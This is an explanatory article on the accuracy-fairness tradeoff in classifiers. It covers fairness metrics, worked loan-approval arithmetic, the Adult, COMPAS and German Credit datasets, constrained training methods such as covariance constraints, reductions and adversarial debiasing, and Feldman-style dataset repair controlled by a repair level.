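# Accuracy and Group Fairness in Classification: Constrained Training, Dataset Repair, and Tuning the Repair Level

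## What is traded against what, and at which stage can it be changed?

Research on group fairness in machine learning studies how evenly a classifier's decisions fall on different groups of people. A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably won't. It can be right about equally often for two groups and still do one of them more harm. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) reports that its accuracy was 67% for Black defendants and 69% for white ones, but that Black defendants were mistakenly rated high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Engineers can reduce such disparities, but usually lose some accuracy. Part of that loss follows from arithmetic, and part depends on the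 method they use.

The training data record each person's features (such as education, income and past convictions), a label Y and a sensitive attribute S. Y is 1 for a favourable outcome and 0 for an unfavourable one, and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction of Y. S is the group characteristic, such as sex or race, across which an analyst measures fairness; it is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the unprivileged group. Deleting S does not ensure fairness, because other features often predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings.

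### Measures of correctness and fairness

Correctness is how well the predictions match the recorded labels. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Precision is the share of favourable predictions that are right, and recall is the share of people with a favourable label who receive a favourable prediction. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 10% of applicants are qualified, a rule that rejects everyone has an accuracy of 0.90 and a recall of zero.

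Two fairness conditions dominate the literature. Demographic parity requires that groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates, whatever their labels. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so it compares qualified people with qualified people and unqualified with unqualified. Four formulas measure how far a classifier departs from them:

- Disparate impact ratio: DI = Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=0) / Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=1)
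- Demographic parity difference: Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=0)
- True positive rate gap: Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=1) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=0)
- True negative rate gap: Pr(Ŷ=0 | Y=0, S=1) − Pr(Ŷ=0 | Y=0, S=0)

The ideal value is 1 for DI, which indicates perfect parity, and 0 for the other three measures. The true negative rate gap is the false positive rate gap with its sign reversed. The ratio of acceptance rates can stay the same while the difference changes a lot. For example, rates of 2% and 4% give the same DI as rates of 20% and 40%, but a tenth of the difference.

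People rarely insist on perfect parity in practice. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) took its DI threshold of 0.8 from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", and much later work uses the same figure. A constraint's slack is the amount of unfairness it still allows, which rises from zero when the requirement is relaxed from a DI of exactly 1 to a DI of at least 0.8.

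### Three places to intervene

In dataset repair, or pre-processing, the engineer changes feature values, labels, weights or sampling, then trains an ordinary classifier, the downstream model, on the result. Constrained training, or in-processing, changes the training objective or algorithm so that the fitted model meets a fairness condition. Post-processing changes the trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a different cut-off score for each group. Repair works with any downstream model, as Islam and colleagues point out, but it happens before there are predictions to check. Constrained training acts on the predictions directly, but the engineer must be able to change the training procedure. Post-processing requires no retraining, but it requires each person's group at the moment of decision and doesn't use the other features.

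Some methods are hard to assign to a single stage. One well-known method, learned fair representations, trains a new encoding of the data that hides group membership. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counts it as pre-processing, while *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues) puts it in a fourth, hybrid category.

### The price of parity for 200 applicants

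Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for a loan, and 40 people in the privileged group and 20 in the unprivileged group are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts those 60. It makes no errors, so both equalized-odds gaps are zero, but its DI is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

Raising DI requires decisions that differ from the labels, and each of these counts as an error. If the lender rejects x qualified applicants from the privileged group and accepts y unqualified ones from the unprivileged group, DI becomes (20 + y)/(40 − x). For DI to reach 0.8, y + 0.8x must be at least 12. Accepting 12 unqualified applicants achieves this with the fewest errors and leaves 188 of 200 decisions correct, an accuracy of 0.94. Using only rejections would take 15 errors. For DI to reach 1, x + y must be at least 20, in any combination, so accuracy is at most 0.90.

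| Decision rule | Accepted (privileged / unprivileged) | Accuracy | DI | True positive rate gap | True negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 40 / 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 12 more from the unprivileged group | 40 / 32 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Accept 20 more from the unprivileged group | 40 / 40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reject 20 qualified from the privileged group | 20 / 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |

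The last two rules have the same accuracy and the same DI, although one approves 80 loans and the other 40. Their F1 scores differ (0.86 and 0.80), so the apparent loss of correctness from parity depends on which measure one reports.

The 20 errors illustrate a general result. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a favourable label. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate cannot be smaller than the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate, because each surplus or missing acceptance is an error. If both groups have the same acceptance rate, the two distances must add up to at least the difference between the base rates, here 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. This bound applies to every method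 at every stage. However, it does not depend on the sizes of the groups, while overall accuracy does. If the unprivileged group had only 10 applicants, 2 of them qualified, two extra acceptances would bring parity and overall accuracy would still be 0.98.

A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, so imposing that constraint does not reduce its accuracy. Hardt and colleagues use this as an argument against demographic parity, which rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ between groups. Their argument depends on the recorded labels being correct, which critics of the data dispute. Equalized odds can still reduce accuracy for imperfect classifiers, because their error rates usually differ between groups to begin with.

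In experiments, the loss of accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. On a census dataset, Islam and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic regression was already close to equalized odds but had a very low DI. Methods that aimed at DI lost much more accuracy than most of those that aimed at equalized odds. A reported loss of accuracy therefore means little without the fairness measure and the slack allowed.

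Real classifiers are also well short of perfect, so reducing disparity need not lower their accuracy. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out which combinations of utility and disparity are possible, given the groups' sizes and base rates. They proved that any classifier below a certain level of utility has an alternative with zero disparity and at least the same utility. In the loan example, that level corresponds to an accuracy of 0.90, so a classifier with 85% accuracy has an alternative with full parity and no loss of accuracy.

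That alternative may not be achievable in practice, because the proof constructs it using the labels, which nobody has for new applicants. But it does seem possible to reduce disparity somewhat without losing utility. Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) up to 100 times on resampled census data and kept the version with the least disparity on separate evaluation data. Average disparity fell on fresh test data, and utility did not. So when a real method loses accuracy to reach parity, base rates alone rarely explain the loss. The rest comes from information missing from the features, or from the method.

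### When one method is better than another

A classifier is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other classifier does better on one of the two measures without doing worse on the other. In the loan example, the rules with accuracy 1.00 at DI 0.5, 0.94 at DI 0.8 and 0.90 at DI 1 are all on the frontier.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, formally measure fairness by the gap between the groups' error rates. They show that the shape of the accuracy-fairness frontier depends on the information available for prediction. If one group has the higher error rate even under the rule that is best for it, as can happen when its records are poorer, the frontier includes rules that narrow the gap while raising both groups' error rates.

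Suppose one method has accuracy 0.94 and DI 0.8, and another has accuracy 0.90 and DI 1. Neither is better. The first is four points more accurate only because it allows a lower DI, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss. A third method with accuracy 0.90 and DI 0.8 is worse than both, because it is less accurate than the first at equal fairness and less fair than the second at equal accuracy. One result ranks above another only if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

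Most methods have a setting that moves them along a curve of accuracy and fairness results. In constrained training, it is typically the slack in the fairness constraint. In one kind of dataset repair, it is the repair level λ, which sets how far feature values move, from 0 (data unchanged) to 1 (full repair). It therefore makes sense to compare whole curves. *fairlib* (2022), which presents a software framework for such experiments, recommends finding the best fairness at a fixed level of performance, and the best performance at a fixed level of fairness. According to *Fair Enough* (2023), if two curves cross, each method is better only within a certain range.

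Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two mistakes that have distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers compared methods at different levels of slack and with different underlying models, so a better learning algorithm could be mistaken for a better fairness method. A comparison that avoids both mistakes still holds only for the fairness measure it used. In the tests in *FairRF* (2026), reweighting the data for a logistic regression did best on demographic parity difference, another method built on random forests did best on the average equalized-odds gap, and no method was clearly best on the true positive rate gap alone.

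### The datasets behind the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 500 articles on fairness and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. The base rates below are from Islam and colleagues, with the COMPAS figures inverted so that not reoffending is the favourable label.

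| Dataset | People | Favourable label | Base rate, unprivileged | Base rate, privileged | DI of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | 11% (women) | 32% (men) | 0.34 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | No reoffence within two years | 49% (African-American) | 61% (all others) | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Low credit risk | 65% (women) | 71% (men) | 0.92 |

A perfect classifier would roughly meet the 0.8 threshold on COMPAS and exceed it on German Credit. Of the three datasets, only Adult has labels far from parity. Because the smaller group is at most half the population, a rule with access to the labels could still close Adult's 21-point gap by misclassifying at most 10.5% of people. Its accuracy would be at least 0.895, compared with 0.85 for the standard logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained on Adult.

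Adult comes from a US census survey of March 1994, and its main weakness is its income threshold of $50,000. Ding and colleagues show that this was the 76th percentile of US incomes that year, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The large majority of women in the data therefore have the unfavourable label, and the logistic regression correctly classifies 92.7% of women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold and applied one method from each stage, reaching parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate the accuracy lost in reaching parity elsewhere. Ding and colleagues also released replacement datasets from newer census surveys, including an income task with about 1.7 million records. On these datasets, the effect of the same method varies greatly between US states.

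The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool scored in 2013 and 2014. Journalists compiled it by matching records from several public sources. Fabris and colleagues list its problems, including clerical errors, redundant variables and information that leaks from the outcome into the features. Researchers clean the data in different ways, which makes results hard to compare across papers. Its label also records re-arrest, which is not the same as reoffending.

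German Credit is the weakest of the three datasets. It describes borrowers at one regional bank between 1973 and 1975, all of whom had already received a loan. Sex cannot be recovered from it, because one code covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. The table's rates for "women" and "men" are therefore mislabeled, and so is every fairness result based on them. The dataset is also small. A 30% test set, the share that Islam and colleagues used, contains 300 people, so an accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods.

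Base rates limit dataset repair, constrained training, and post-processing alike, so if one stage does reliably better than another, the advantage must come from the information it uses or from how closely an engineer can control the result. Islam and colleagues found that repair and constrained training both balanced correctness and fairness better than post-processing did. They found no significant difference between repair and constrained training, but the results of repair varied with the downstream model, so they did not conclude that repair always matches constrained training.

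## How does training under a fairness constraint trade accuracy for fairness?

Ordinary training searches a family of classifiers for the one with the smallest loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the recorded labels. Constrained training searches only the classifiers whose unfairness is within an allowed limit, called the slack. A smaller slack leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so the smallest possible loss on the training data either stays the same or rises.

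The search is the hard part because most training algorithms adjust a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. An acceptance rate does not provide such a direction, since it stays constant while the boundary between acceptance and rejection moves between applicants and jumps when the boundary passes one of them. Engineers therefore constrain a smoother proxy, retrain an ordinary classifier on reweighted data until its acceptance rates are close enough, or train the classifier against a second model that predicts S from the classifier's output.

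### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, used a covariance as the proxy. Logistic regression and many other classifiers compute a signed distance from the decision boundary for each applicant. It is positive for acceptance and negative for rejection, and a larger number means a clearer case. In a linear classifier with parameters θ, the distance for an applicant with features x is θᵀx. The constraint limits the covariance between this distance and the sensitive attribute:

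|(1/N) · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄) · θᵀxᵢ| ≤ c

N is the number of people in the training data, S̄ is the share of them in the privileged group, and c is the slack. The covariance is positive if privileged applicants have larger distances on average. S appears only in the constraint, so classifying an applicant doesn't require knowing their group.

To get the best accuracy under a fairness limit, the engineer minimizes the usual loss L(θ) subject to this constraint. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. No other classifier in the family has both a lower loss and a lower covariance than the one at this minimum.

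To get the best fairness under an accuracy limit, the engineer minimizes the absolute covariance subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) · L(θ*), where θ* are the parameters from ordinary training. With γ = 0.05, the training loss may rise by up to 5%. A 5% rise in loss need not lower accuracy by five points, because the loss also depends on how far each person is from the boundary. Zafar and colleagues had US law in mind, under which employers may justify some disparate impact by business necessity but must cause as little of it as their performance needs allow.

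The accuracy limit can also apply to individuals. On the Adult dataset, Zafar and colleagues found that classifiers trained under a limit on total loss reached parity by moving some men out of the favourable class and some women into it. They then added limits that kept every man the ordinary classifier had accepted in the favourable class. The new classifiers reached parity by accepting more people of both sexes, but were less accurate at the same DI.

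### Zero covariance with unequal acceptance rates

The slack c limits the covariance, not DI or the difference between acceptance rates. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, show that the covariance equals the gap between the two groups' mean distances, multiplied by N₀N₁/N², where N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes and N is their sum. The covariance is therefore zero whenever the two groups have the same mean distance, even if very different shares of each group are above zero and so accepted.

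Take two applicants from each group. Both privileged applicants have a distance of +1, and the unprivileged applicants have +3 and −1. Each group's mean is 1, so the covariance is zero and the classifier meets the constraint even with c = 0. Yet it accepts 100% of one group and 50% of the other. One very clear acceptance has offset a rejection. Adding the same number to every distance, which amounts to moving the cut-off, changes the acceptance rates but not the covariance:

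| Change to every distance | Privileged | Unprivileged | Covariance | Acceptance rates (privileged / unprivileged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1 | +3, −1 | 0 | 100% / 50% |
| Subtract 2 | −1, −1 | +1, −3 | 0 | 0% / 50% |
| Add 2 | +3, +3 | +5, +1 | 0 | 100% / 100% |

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved the general result that the covariance does not depend on the classifier's intercept. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) explains why by deriving the same constraint from demographic parity. The derivation replaces the step from rejection to acceptance with a straight line, which makes the intercept cancel out.

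The constraint also has little effect on flexible models. Such a model can change one applicant's distance from the decision boundary while barely changing the others. If unprivileged applicants have the lower mean distance, the model can close the gap in means by moving an applicant it already accepts from +3 to +5, which changes no decision. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset. The slack had no influence on the gap in acceptance rates when they allowed complex decision boundaries, but a smaller slack did narrow that gap when the boundaries were simpler.

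In practice the proxy often works for linear models. Zafar and colleagues found that DI rose steadily as they reduced c on Adult and on a bank marketing dataset. But they acknowledged that this relationship was only empirical and depends on the classifier and the data. An engineer who needs a DI of 0.8 therefore has to try several values of c and measure DI for each.

Lohaus and colleagues automated that kind of search in a method called SearchFair. It adds a convex proxy for the gap in acceptance rates to the loss, with an adjustable weight, then trains the classifier and measures the actual gap. Raising the weight from zero to a large value usually reverses which group has the higher rate. Under fairly mild conditions the gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in between brings it to zero, and SearchFair finds it by repeatedly halving the interval. The gaps were close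 to zero on all six datasets they tried. On Adult, however, SearchFair and every other method that reached demographic parity produced a nearly constant classifier, one that gives almost everyone the same decision.

### Repeated reweighting

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the acceptance rates themselves. Their method requires only a learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each training example. For demographic parity, each group's acceptance rate must be within ε of the overall rate, where ε is the slack. Each constraint has a multiplier, which sets how much a violation counts relative to a classification error. The algorithm repeats four steps:

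1. Convert the current multipliers into a cost of accepting and a cost of rejecting each person in the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier to minimize the total cost.
3. Measure the new classifier's acceptance rates. Raise the multiplier of each constraint that it violates by more than the slack, and lower the multipliers of the others.
4. Stop when the average of all the classifiers so far is close enough to the optimum.

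Before any fairness adjustment, rejecting a qualified applicant or accepting an unqualified one has a cost of 1, and a correct decision has a cost of 0. If the privileged group has the higher acceptance rate, the multipliers add δ to the cost of accepting its members and subtract δ · N₁/N₀ from the cost of accepting unprivileged applicants. For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the label as well as the group.

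An ordinary learner can handle these costs because they are equivalent to new labels and weights. The new label is the cheaper decision, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. For two groups of equal size:

| Applicant | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, qualified | accept, 1.0 | accept, 0.7 | reject, 0.2 |
| Privileged, unqualified | reject, 1.0 | reject, 1.3 | reject, 2.2 |
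| Unprivileged, qualified | accept, 1.0 | accept, 1.3 | accept, 2.2 |
| Unprivileged, unqualified | reject, 1.0 | reject, 0.7 | accept, 0.2 |

Small multipliers therefore reweight the data, and large ones also relabel some of it, so the method is closely related to dataset repair. Agarwal and colleagues note that their search can reach the same weights as an established repair method that reweights the data once, before training. The reductions algorithm instead corrects the weights after each round, using feedback from the classifier.

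The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. The loan example with 200 applicants shows why randomization may be necessary. Suppose the features reveal exactly who is qualified and who belongs to which group. While δ is below 1, the perfect classifier has the lowest cost, and DI stays at 0.5. Once δ exceeds 1, the lowest-cost classifier rejects all 100 privileged applicants and accepts all 100 unprivileged ones. Neither classifier is near parity, but using the perfect one with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6 accepts a third of each group on average. The expected accuracy is 0.90, the highest that full parity allows in this example.

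Randomization also means that two identical applicants can receive different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search as an alternative, which trains one classifier for each of many values of δ and keeps the one with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over one number and equalized odds over two. With four groups, they require searches over three and six numbers, which take too much computation.

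The slack here refers to real acceptance rates. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that two groups' rates can differ by up to twice the slack, since one may be above the overall rate and the other below it. With ε = 0.05 and groups of equal size, the constraint allows acceptance rates of 50% and 40% (a DI of 0.8), but also 20% and 10% (a DI of 0.5).

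### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a classifier that predicts Y together with an adversary that predicts S from the classifier's output. If even a strong adversary predicts S no better with that output than without it, the output contains no information about S, which is demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y, so the output improves its predictions only if it contains information about S beyond what Y already provides.

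Each training step updates both models. The adversary's parameters move so as to reduce its own loss. The classifier's parameters move against the following direction, where g_P is the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_A is the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's parameters:

g_P − (projection of g_P onto g_A) − α · g_A

Using g_P alone would be ordinary training. Subtracting the projection prevents a step towards higher accuracy from making S easier to predict. The last term makes S harder to predict, and a larger α gives it more weight. So α controls the balance between accuracy and fairness, but its value does not correspond to a specific amount of unfairness.

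The method removes only the patterns that the adversary can find. In the example with distances of +1 and +1 against +3 and −1, a linear adversary would find no difference between the groups, because their means are the same. Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary an adjustable parameter that can turn the classifier's score into something close to a yes-or-no decision. Such an adversary would detect the unequal acceptance rates.

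On Adult, with equalized odds as the target, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates show who bore the change:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |

The true positive rates for men and women became nearly equal because the men's rate fell, while the share of high-earning women classified correctly barely rose. The paper's prediction counts also imply that DI rose only from 0.32 to 0.54.

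Zhang and colleagues describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy". Poor settings made training diverge, and at first the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α gradually during training helped. Their proofs assume that both models converge and that the adversary's loss has a convenient shape, and they concede that neural networks rarely meet these assumptions. Adversarial training therefore gives the engineer less control than the other methods, but it works with any model trained by gradients and with continuous S.

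### Constrained gradient boosting

A later method uses multipliers in gradient boosting, which builds a classifier by adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. Gradient boosting is among the strongest methods for tabular data such as loan records. The reductions algorithm can use it, but has to train a complete boosted model in every round.

*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the multipliers during a single training run instead. Each new tree reduces the sum of the usual loss and a smooth proxy for the constraint, with the proxy weighted by the multipliers. The algorithm then measures the actual violation, such as the difference between the groups' false positive rates, and raises or lowers the multipliers accordingly. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary boosted model. In the paper's test on census income data,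 the reductions algorithm took about 22 times as long.

Measuring the real rates does not fix every problem with a proxy. FairGBM's proxy for the acceptance rate is the group average of log(1 + eᶠ), where f is the model's score. With the four applicants' distances as scores, the proxy is 1.31 for the group with 100% acceptance and 1.68 for the group with 50%. This order is wrong because a single high score can dominate the average.

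The constraint also holds only at the cut-off used in training. If an engineer later moves the cut-off to approve fewer people, the groups' rates may diverge again. Cruz and colleagues faced this problem with a bank's fraud model, which was allowed to block at most 5% of legitimate customers. They added the 5% limit as a further constraint, so that the standard cut-off met both the limit and the fairness condition. The reductions algorithm could not do this because it outputs a decision without a score.

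### Why fairness on training data may not carry over

A slack setting guarantees different things on the training data depending on the method. The covariance constraint guarantees a limit on the covariance but does not guarantee anything about acceptance rates. The reductions algorithm guarantees that the actual rates are within the slack, plus a small error that more rounds of training can reduce. Adversarial training does not guarantee any particular level of fairness.

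Even a guarantee about real rates applies only to the people in the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' test data, only 590 of the 5,421 women had a high income. A true positive rate of about 55% measured on 590 people has a standard error of 2 percentage points, even if the classifier was fixed beforehand. Training adds to the problem because it selects a classifier partly for its small gap on one sample, and that gap is small partly by chance. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most families of classifiers, the possible excess violation on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a group's size. For equalized odds, the relevant size is the number of people in the group who have a given label.

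*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on COMPAS with neural networks, comparing ordinary training with three methods that penalize unfairness. Under all four, groups differed more on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some of the fairness methods slightly narrowed this gap between training and test data, while others widened it, in certain cases doubling it. The training figures for those methods were therefore a poorer guide to their test results, though the results were not necessarily less fair than those of ordinary training.

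Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the discrepancy, which grows with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 1,000 people, this sum is 2.7 times as large with a 900-to-100 split as with an even one. The limit also grows with how much information the fitted model retains about the training sample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that fairness carries over if the model depends only to a limited degree on its sample and no group is vanishingly small.

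*Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that constraints on exact acceptance rates tend to produce models that place many people very close to the decision boundary. A tiny shift then moves people across it, and parity disappears on new data. Zafar's covariance is a cruder measure of parity, but it accounts for how far people are from the boundary.

One remedy is to set the multipliers on separate data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, fit the model on a training set and adjust the multipliers according to violations on a validation set. A model may have millions of parameters, but there are only a few multipliers, so they are much less likely to overfit the data used to set them. In theory, the remaining violation depends on the size of the validation set and no longer on the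 complexity of the model. The paper's experiments also showed better fairness on new data. The drawback is that fewer examples are left for fitting the model.

Fairness drops much less on new data when the dataset is large. In the FairGBM test, which used the large census income dataset from Ding and colleagues, the average fairness score was 99.5% on the data used to select models and 99.3% on the test data. None of these results covers a change in the population, such as a move to another state or a later year.

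### Current use and recent improvements

The reductions approach is the best documented of these methods in current software. The code that Agarwal and colleagues released grew into the open-source package Fairlearn. Another open-source toolkit, AI Fairness 360, includes both the grid search and adversarial debiasing. In version 0.6.1, the grid search works with any learner that produces yes-or-no predictions, according to *BiMi Sheets*. *FIFA* (2022) improves the reductions approach for data in which some groups or labels are rare by replacing the usual training loss. It reports a significant gain in how well fairness carries over to new data.

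Zafar's covariance constraint now serves largely as a baseline for newer proxies. One defect is that a classifier can reduce the covariance just by shrinking its parameters. Halving them all halves every distance but changes no decision. In an illustrative problem in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, the covariance approach left all parameters near zero and the predictions uninformative. A tighter convex approximation of the real constraint balanced accuracy and fairness better, and a modified version of it also did better on new data.

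Khatti and colleagues give up convexity to approximate the acceptance rates more closely. They replace the distance with a smooth curve that runs from 0 for clear rejections to 1 for clear acceptances, so one very large distance can no longer offset a rejection. For the four applicants, the standard S-shaped curve (the sigmoid) gives group averages of 0.73 and 0.61, a gap of 0.12, even though the covariance was zero. Multiplying the distances by 10 first makes the curve steeper and widens the gap to 0.50, the true difference in acceptance rates. If every value is close to 0 or 1, a small gap between the group averages ensures a small gap in acceptance rates on the training data.

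They also impose the limit as a strict constraint, whereas many earlier methods add a weighted penalty to the loss. With a penalty, the engineer has to retrain with different weights until the unfairness is acceptable, and Khatti and colleagues found that a heavy penalty could reduce accuracy sharply. The strict constraint had a milder effect on accuracy. It also lets the engineer set the permitted unfairness directly and can cover several fairness measures at once.

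## How does repairing a dataset work, and what does the repair level control?

An engineer can repair a dataset by moving feature values, weighting some people more than others, changing labels, or replacing the features with a new encoding. The repair level λ comes from Feldman and colleagues' method, which moves feature values. It sets how far the values move, but doesn't directly set how unequal the predictions will be.

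### Hiding group membership

Feldman and colleagues reasoned that if nobody can predict S from the features, no classifier that uses only those features can accept the groups at very different rates. They made this precise with the balanced error rate, which is the average of a predictor's error rates on the two groups and equals 0.5 for random guessing.

Any classifier can also be used to predict S if we treat each acceptance as a guess that the applicant is privileged. If it accepts a share a₀ of the unprivileged group and a share a₁ of the privileged group, its balanced error rate as a predictor of S is (1 + a₀ − a₁)/2. At a DI of 0.8, a₁ equals 1.25 · a₀, so the balanced error rate is 1/2 − a₀/8.

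For example, acceptance rates of 40% for the unprivileged group and 50% for the privileged group give a balanced error rate of 0.45. If every predictor of S has a higher error rate than that, no classifier that accepts at least 40% of the unprivileged group can have a DI of 0.8 or less. The guarantee is much weaker when acceptances are rare. Rates of 4% and 5% give a balanced error rate of 0.495, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.5 of random guessing.

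### The repair step by step

For a single numeric feature, the repair has three steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group, such as the 95th percentile of women.
2. Find the value at that rank in every group, and take the median of those values as the target. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Move the person's value a fraction λ of the way to the target.

Repaired value = (1 − λ) · original value + λ · target

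At λ = 0 the data stay as they were. At λ = 1 the feature has the same distribution in every group, so on its own it contains no information about S. Repair doesn't change the labels or the order of people within a group. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented SAT scores. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 have the same rank in their groups, and full repair gives both 625.

The median is the target because it minimizes the total distance the groups' distributions have to move. This distance is the earth mover's distance, which for a single feature is the average gap between two groups' values at the same rank. With two groups, any point between the two values at each rank gives the same total, and the midpoint moves both groups equally far.

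A 1997 Texas law also selected people by rank within a group, giving the top 10% of every high school class a place at the University of Texas. Feldman and colleagues mention it to show that the groups in a repair need not be defined by S. For example, an engineer could rank students within their high schools, which are correlated with race.

### The same repair level, different disparities

Suppose three unprivileged applicants have scores of 10, 20 and 30, and three privileged applicants have 20, 40 and 60. The two lowest scores, 10 and 20, have a midpoint of 15. The midpoints for the middle and top ranks are 30 and 45, so full repair gives both groups 15, 30 and 45. If a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 32, DI changes as follows:

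| λ | Unprivileged scores | Privileged scores | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 40, 60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.5, 21, 31.5 | 19.5, 39, 58.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5, 25, 37.5 | 17.5, 35, 52.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 14.5, 29, 43.5 | 15.5, 31, 46.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 15, 30, 45 | 15, 30, 45 | 1 |

The scores move steadily as λ increases, but DI changes only twice. It rises to 0.5 at a λ of about 0.13, when the top unprivileged score reaches 32, and stays there through λ = 0.8. Just above that, the middle privileged score falls below 32, and DI rises to 1 and remains there up to full repair. No repair level gives a DI of 0.8. In a large dataset, DI would change in more and smaller steps, but their positions would still depend on how many people are close to the cut-off.

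Feldman and colleagues proved that this repair moves each group's distribution exactly a fraction λ of the distance to the target distribution. In the example, the two groups' average scores start 20 points apart, and the gap after repair is 20 · (1 − λ).

The fixed cut-off is also unrealistic, because the engineer trains the downstream model after the repair, and training on the repaired scores would move the cut-off. Suppose the top unprivileged applicant and the top two privileged applicants have favourable labels. On the original scores, a cut-off of 25 classifies all six people correctly, with a DI of 0.5. At λ = 0.9, the old cut-off of 32 would give a DI of 1, but a cut-off of 30 classifies everyone correctly and returns DI to 0.5, so retraining undoes the effect of the repair. The two middle applicants, who have different labels, get the same score only at λ = 1. Any cut-off then selects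 both groups at the same rate and misclassifies at least one person.

This example is extreme because the six applicants' scores match their labels perfectly. In real data, many people with similar scores have different labels, so a model can't recover as much from a nearly complete repair. But the same λ can still lead to different disparities with different models, so an engineer has to train the model to find out how large the disparity will be.

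### Geometric and combinatorial repair

The formula above describes what Feldman and colleagues call geometric repair. Their combinatorial repair has the same endpoint at λ = 1 but measures distance in ranks. It lines up the groups' values at a given rank and moves the person a number of places along that line.

Suppose there are five groups whose values at one rank are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50, so the median is 2. At λ = 0.5, geometric repair moves the person with 50 halfway to the median, to 26. Combinatorial repair moves the person half the number of places. Since 50 is two places above the median, the person moves one place, to 3. With only two groups, combinatorial repair would have just two values to choose from. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues instead counted places among all the valid values of the feature.

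Combinatorial repair therefore produces only values that already occur, which is useful for features such as the number of children. However, it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Geometric repair always keeps the order within groups, but it can produce impossible values, such as 2.5 children. The two versions gave similar results in Feldman and colleagues' tests.

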